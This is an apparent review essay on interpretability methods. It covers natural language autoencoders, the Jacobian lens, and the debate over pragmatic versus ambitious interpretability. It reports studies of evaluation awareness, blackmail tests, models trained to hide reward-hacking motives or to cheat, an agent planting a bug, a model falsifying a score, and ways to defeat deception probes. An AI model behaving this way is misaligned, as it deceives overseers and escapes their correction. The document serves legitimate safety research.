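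- When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

There is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages don't show how often the model believes it is in a test, because one flagged description is enough to count a whole transcript as aware. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 200 at random, 22% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would count as aware (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations suggests that errors are much rarer than that in ordinary text, but they might be more common in text that looks like a benchmark.

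The verbalizer, a trained copy of Opus 4.6, might also recognise a test that the original model had not. Some flagged descriptions merely identified the text as matching the format of a SWE-bench task. If the activation encodes that format, the verbalizer could supply the benchmark's name itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains, but they think it has less opportunity to do so than a model answering a follow-up question with the whole transcript in view.

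On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's text did, missing some in which the model had written that it suspected a test. Part of the reason is that the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, and the researchers don't know why. NLAs can detect suspicion that a transcript doesn't reveal, but the model may still suspect a test when they flag nothing.

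### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a motive trained into a model. They used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

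The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use various tools. It won if it discovered that the model was exploiting its knowledge of reward models, but not if it only found the chocolate.

The auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data as the NLA did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

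Two choices probably made the task easier for the NLA. It began as a copy of the model being investigated, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The researchers also read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described particular habits but not the motive. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, it often found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

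### False details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For the rhyme, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage did not mention.

In a check of the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and repeated claims in the descriptions, and try to confirm what they find by other means.

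They also checked for hidden codes, because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together and could learn to pass information through word choice or the order of points in ways a human reader would miss. If they did, rewriting the text without changing its meaning should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it more, but a summary also leaves out information.

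All these checks concern information that researchers can compare with the text, which they can't do for a claim that the model suspects its user of lying. Repetition may help with such claims too, but nobody has shown that a rule learned from claims about Korean history also holds for claims about what a model believes.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The supervised start depends on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of what happens when those guesses are false. Researchers used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started with Claude's ordinary guesses, while for the other the researchers told Claude to write only false statements about the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true.

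| Claude's guesses | True claims after the supervised start | True claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although nearly everything one of them wrote was false. Reinforcement learning removes some useless text. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 steps. But a false claim can remain if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

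This may be partly because the descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token, which Claude tended to quote correctly even when told to say false things. An NLA whose guesses contained only this final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. A high score may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the description.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the team used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false claims than either of these, yet its FVE was only 0.61. This supports the argument that FVE doesn't measure whether an NLA's claims are true.

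*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument more generally. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, because the decoder can learn to correct for consistent errors in the description.

In a related result, Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. If a verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations, every score would stay the same but the descriptions would mislead every human reader.

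Denamganaï then tested what a reader could learn from real NLAs. A language model received a description and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar ones, in which one or two claims were false. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score was 0.615, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accounts themselves gave some clues, because the score was still 0.563 when the description came from a different conversation. The right description closed only a small part of the remaining gap:

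(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was about 25%. A reader with the transcript closed more than 90% of the gap. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from. This matches Anthropic's advice to trust themes over details, but it is a problem for an auditor who needs to know whether a particular claim is true.

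Denamganaï also tested whether NLA descriptions could tell an auditor something the transcript couldn't, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple probe found this information in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its influence. Neither an activation oracle nor the logit lens matched the probe.

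### Attempts to improve the method

Some outside results are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and the NLA's descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

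Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLA paper, tested whether NLA descriptions can recover information that a model has but doesn't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions conveyed something that its own answers left out. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so descriptions of its activations would have less to add on these questions.

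They also trained an improved NLA that reads activations from many layers and from earlier positions in the text, with a short final phase in which another model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

Chen (2026) changed the training objective in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description rather than a single one. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had instead found that the rate of false claims stayed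 roughly flat in their Claude models.

Training an NLA for longer does not always improve its descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at conveying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer.

None of their changes made NLAs better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï found such information with a probe, though in different models and with different hints, so the verbalizer may lose at least some of it when turning the activation into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia and asked outside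 researchers to contribute reliable tests that are hard to game.

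## Reading the words a model is disposed to say: the Jacobian lens, July 2026

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces only a ranked list of single tokens for an activation. It doesn't require training a second model to write them. A natural language autoencoder writes whole sentences about an activation, but many of their details are false. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from "8" to "6". They claim that the listed words belong to a small set of representations that the model can report, control and reason with.

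### From a small change to a list of words

A change to the residual stream at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activations at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change. The Jacobian is a matrix in which each entry gives how much one number in the last layer changes per unit of change in one number at the earlier layer.

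A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing with the concept in that prompt. To keep only the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

The average covers starting positions t, the same or later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens then applies the model's usual last step, with W for the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores:

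lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the rescaling and the softmax. In the last layer, the first number of an activation is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". A middle layer stores them in the reverse order, so its activation of (1, 2) contains more "spider" than "eight".

| Matrix applied to (1, 2) | Rows of the matrix | "spider" | "eight" |
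|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian from a question about a spider's legs | (0, 1), (1, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| Jacobian from a description of a web | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Jacobian from a story about a spider missing two legs | (0, 1), (1, −2) | 2 | −3 |
| Average of the three | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| No correction (logit lens) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

In the question about legs, more "spider" leads to more "eight", and in the story it leads to less. Averaging cancels these two effects and keeps what the three texts have in common, so "spider" ranks first. The effects would not cancel this neatly in real texts, but few real texts use "spider" to produce a number, so averaging would still shrink the effect on "eight".

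The last row shows the error that the J-lens corrects. The logit lens reads the middle layer as if it were the last, so it gets the two numbers the wrong way round. On a real prompt whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens's top words went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers got deeper. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only word fragments before that. The tuned lens skipped "Mars" and showed "red" almost throughout.

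The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but swapping concepts along its directions changes the model's answers most often. Its advantage over the logit lens is smaller than one might expect from the mathematics. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic invited to comment, points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain comes from counting words the model might say later.

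### The J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that favours that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding and subtracting enough lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, can produce when each has a positive weight.

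With 25 active lens vectors, the J-space is a collection of 25-dimensional cones, one for every possible choice of 25 tokens. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, which would have to contain the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each. For example, suppose there are three lens vectors in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and only one may be active at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin, and neither the sum of two of the vectors nor the negative of any one lies on any of these rays.

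The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more lens vectors typically improved the copy of an activation no more than adding random directions did. The lists make little sense in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they contain concepts that persist over several tokens, and in the last layers they become predictions of the next token.

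### Testing the workspace claim

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space plays a similar role in Claude.

The researchers first tested verbal report. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" ranked high on the lens's list of words just before the model answered. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside the model, it answered "Rugby". This is not surprising, because the method looks for directions that affect what the model says.

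A stricter test compared the J-space with the rest of the same concept's representation. The researchers made a vector for each concept from the model's activations when the model was asked about it. They then split the vector into a J-space part, which 16 lens vectors could produce, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to change the item the model was representing. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped it from altering the J-space in later layers.

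The model can also hold a concept in the J-space on request. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. But the citrus result may show less control than it seems to, since merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly helped keep it out, though calling the concept irrelevant worked better.

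To test reasoning beyond the spider prompt, the team used 90 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. They built a vector for each step without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the step in different ways. Swapping only the J-space part of one step's vector for another's produced the answer that matched the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the J-space was held fixed. The list also showed the order of steps, with 21, then 42, then 49 appearing as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

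A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. The same exchange of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanges produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

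Finally, the researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to say next. The model still wrote fluently. Its scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, even when the researchers did this over the widest range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, which fits the argument that written reasoning serves as working memory.

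Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible thinking but not automatic processing. The distinction is clear in some cases, such as line breaking. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in its J-space, but the number appears when someone asks how long the line is. The distinction is less clear in other cases, such as open trivia questions, which need little reasoning but on which performance fell sharply when the J-space was suppressed. The team can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and their conclusion is circular if "automatic" only means that a task survives suppression.

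### What the lists contained in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the blackmail test that Anthropic had also used with natural language autoencoders. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's word lists included "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about its own shutdown. The lists also included "fake" and "fictional".

To test whether this evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180. Sonnet 4.5 still refused in the other 167, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. Nanda considers even the 13 hard to interpret. Removing these vectors also makes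 the model less likely to write the words, and what it writes affects what it does next, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a silent suspicion from that of one the model would have written down.

Nanda was more impressed by a case in which an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored the results in its reply and didn't say why. The word lists at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda had not thought of that explanation when he first read the transcript.

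The researchers also examined models that others had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens listed "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests. Another had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and hide it, much like the model that favored chocolate recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in the lists for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not reveal them.

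It is unclear how far these results apply to models that nobody has trained to misbehave. In the cheating model, the suspicious words were already common after training on documents about cheating and before reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so they may partly reflect a topic that training had made prominent in the model's activations. Nanda raises a similar concern about models trained to misbehave in general. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour, less good at confirming them, and prone to false positives if developers use it to monitor for deception.

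### Training a reflection that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They had Haiku 4.5 start on 10,000 tasks and cut each transcript off partway.
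2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone.

The training did not reward honest behaviour in the tasks themselves, and the tests never asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. An automated grader scored the model's dishonesty from 0 to 1, and training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. In role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive a user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

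After training, words like "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in the J-space before the model replied. Removing the vectors for 176 such words brought the dishonesty score on the bug summaries back up to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, a similar removal reversed only part of the gain and made the untrained model more deceptive.

The method worked on two tests of one small model, and at least on the bug summaries, the improvement depended on the words the method had put in the J-space. Nanda likes the method but considers it weak evidence for the workspace claim, because other theories of how language models work could also have led someone to try it.

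### A small share of the variance, one token at a time

In the split experiments, the component with only 6 or 7% of a concept's variance had most of the effect. Variance measures how much activations differ, not how much the later layers depend on the difference. A more serious problem than the component's small size is that a monitor might miss misbehaviour the model had practised often enough to carry out the way it breaks lines, with nothing in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every bad plan.

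The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes more than one token. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". To fix this, the team proposes a template lens, which starts from about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that the word would naturally complete, and the researchers average the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. The resulting vectors can detect "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", and they work about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, they sometimes jump ahead to the answer, and someone has to choose the words in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is an outside attempt at the same problem.

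The lens measures effects on present and later output, so to some extent it must list upcoming words, and it may do nothing more. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the J-lens mathematically as an expectation over the outputs a model anticipates. Some readings are therefore ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, "realistic" appeared in the lens's lists. Gurnee and colleagues think this probably reflected an intent to make the numbers look plausible, but the word could also have been a candidate for the model's next sentence. Their experimental lens for whole phrases mostly produced continuations of the text, and comments on the situation appeared mainly at punctuation and the ends of messages.

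However, Claude was not about to write "spider" or 21, so upcoming words can't explain everything on the list. In a couplet that Claude planned to end with "fight", replacing "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned word had influenced the one before it. Some listed words clearly feed into the computation, but the list alone doesn't show which ones.

### Trying it on open models

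The method takes little enough computing for outsiders to check it. Ten prompts give results almost as good as 1,000, and Nanda's team made a rough lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 processors. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried a ready-made lens on the small open model Gemma 3 4B with a version of the spider prompt. "Spiders" topped the lens's list of words in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

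Nanda and two junior researchers repeated more of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts only weakly affected what the model said it was thinking of, and holding a concept on request worked moderately well. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these results don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are already closely related in the model.

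He still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, mostly because of the experiments on Claude. He doubts the more specific claims, including the division into layers. In Qwen, the boundaries were less clean, and the middle section looked like two or three overlapping bands. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he found no clear three-part structure in open models when using Anthropic's own code.

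*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the method on open models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In one selected example, a model described a game without naming it, and the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens found the right word, though weakly, so the J-lens's extra correction mattered less.

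### Access is not experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report, reasoning and control, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a state. The experiments concern only access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the results don't reveal whether Claude feels anything.

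Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, are bolder. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, a conscious machine needs global availability and self-monitoring. They think the J-space clearly provides the first, and they see early signs of the second. For example, "damn" and words for failure appeared in Claude's lists after it had been told not to think about something, although nobody has shown that its failure to follow the instruction caused them.

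They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing switch in the brain when a stimulus becomes conscious. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they switched sharply from one country to the other. Another follow-up examined capacity, because 25 active lens vectors seemed like a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. The 25 vectors therefore often stand for aspects of the same few ideas.

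Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between Claude and a brain. Within a single pass, a standard transformer has none of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and so probably no continuous sense of self. Dehaene and Naccache don't regard phenomenal consciousness as a separate obstacle, because they expect that problem to disappear once science explains how conscious information is processed. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all of the experimental results without concluding anything about whether Claude has experiences.

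In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel argues that global workspace theory is scientifically trivial if it comes down to what a system can report. The J-lens is based on reportability by design, so this is a strong objection to treating the J-space as evidence of consciousness. It has less force against the findings on reasoning, because the definition of the lens did not guarantee that the same vectors would carry the hidden steps of a calculation.

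In one experiment, researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness. It still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical tone. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help the model write about anyone's experience, so the change in tone is not evidence that Claude has experiences of its own.

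## The dispute over how much must be explained, 2025 to December 2026

An attribution graph explains one token, and the Jacobian lens lists a few words. Neither comes close to explaining a whole model, and researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation is necessary. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls the two positions ambitious and pragmatic. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network completely, from its parts upward. Pragmatic interpretability starts with a measurable safety problem and explains only as much of the model as is needed to solve it.

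### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious position to the pragmatic one in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. The team mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls this a tactical mistake. The reconstructions improved, but the team couldn't say how good they had to be or what the improvements made possible.

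The team learned more by using the autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared an ordinary probe, a classifier that learns a weight for every number in the activation, with a sparse probe, which learns weights for only a few of the autoencoder's features so that a person can see what it relies on. The researchers expected the sparse probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built on meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

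This was mostly false. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with more features could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

A probe that reads only features can't use anything the dictionary leaves out. The task also suited ordinary probes, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody expected.

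### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Their main example of the alternative they want comes from Anthropic. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some simply by comparing a sentence that called the scenario fictional with one that called it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Random directions had no such effect.

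Nanda and colleagues describe this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken safety test, which seems fair. They also write that Sonnet 4.5 chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic, more cautiously, thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. Either way, the researchers needed neither a dictionary of features nor an account of how Sonnet recognises a test.

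The DeepMind team measures progress by pairing a "North Star", the goal it cares about, with a proxy task, an objective test of progress toward that goal. If the goal is to know how a model behaves in real use, a proxy task might be to stop the model from acting as though it is being tested. A proxy task is useful only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error was a bad measure because it did not meet this standard.

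Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when these fail. They also support curiosity-driven projects but want researchers to set a time limit and check the results on a proxy task.

The team doesn't rule out that ambitious work could succeed, and it isn't asking others to stop. But it thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, and most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Nanda once hoped for much more, but according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

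### What partial tools could miss

A proxy task can measure only a problem that someone has already defined. A developer's probes for deception, sabotage and power-seeking may each do well on their own tests but all fail to detect a harmful tendency that nobody thought of. Probes can also miss the things they were built to catch. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall, the share of real cases it catches, to zero. To do this, they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

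*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious work could eventually provide guarantees, for example that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what comparable benefit the pragmatic approach could offer. Such a guarantee would require a nearly complete explanation. If a fifth of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, as in the Dallas example (whose numbers are invented), whatever makes the model dishonest could be in that fifth.

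Others worry about how the pragmatic approach affects research. The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and compete with methods that never look inside the model. Under these conditions, only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that anyone can plan the most important discoveries this way, since Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps.

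Nanda responds to the problem of missed cases by treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A tool that misses many cases is still useful if it catches some that the other tools miss. For example, if a monitor that reads text catches 60% of misbehaviour and an independent probe catches 50%, together they catch 80%. If the probe catches only cases that the text monitor also catches, the total stays at 60%. This is a good argument for using imperfect tools, but it gives no assurance about the 20% that both tools miss even when they are independent.

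### Cammarata's case for neurons

The ambitious approach has long had a practical problem. If networks store features in superposition, individual neurons mean little, and researchers have to train a second network before they can interpret the first. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who previously studied neurons at OpenAI, now thinks the superposition premise was wrong. His informal October 2026 essay spread widely, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in his work.

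*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) starts with the image-recognition network InceptionV1, the source of the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later neurons to recover. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

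Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100% were. He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons. Where a large network had separate neurons for many kinds of car, a small one might have a single neuron for cars. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

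For language models, he proposes that a neuron's odd collection of triggers usually develops through what he calls recursive generalization, in which each use grows out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The distinction matters for safety work because a neuron's unknown uses should then at least be related to the known ones, whereas if networks combined concepts arbitrarily, knowing most of the uses would reveal nothing about the rest.

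Many neurons in current models can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of the typical neuron in their small model.

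His figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a model with a million neurons, even the small remainder would come to between 40,000 and 80,000 poles.

No team could study so many neurons by hand, so Cammarata plans to have AI agents run the experiments and test the explanations on a large scale. His claim is partly that neurons are already there to be studied and that there will soon be enough automated researchers to study them.

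### Testing neurons in language models

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units on each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those units, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role far more important than the rest.

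They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these by prediction:

- Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
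- Text written from a description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom close to the neuron's topic. The second is harder, because a vague description would produce poor guesses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, approached the same question by studying neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so they used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John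 the Evangelist. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Small groups of neurons can also account for some behaviours. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were repeatedly influential together across ten million prompts. Six of them make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing these six changed the next-token probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removing all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers gave a divergence of only 0.053. This evidence is unusually clean, but it covers only a simple rule of grammar.

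### Objections to the claim

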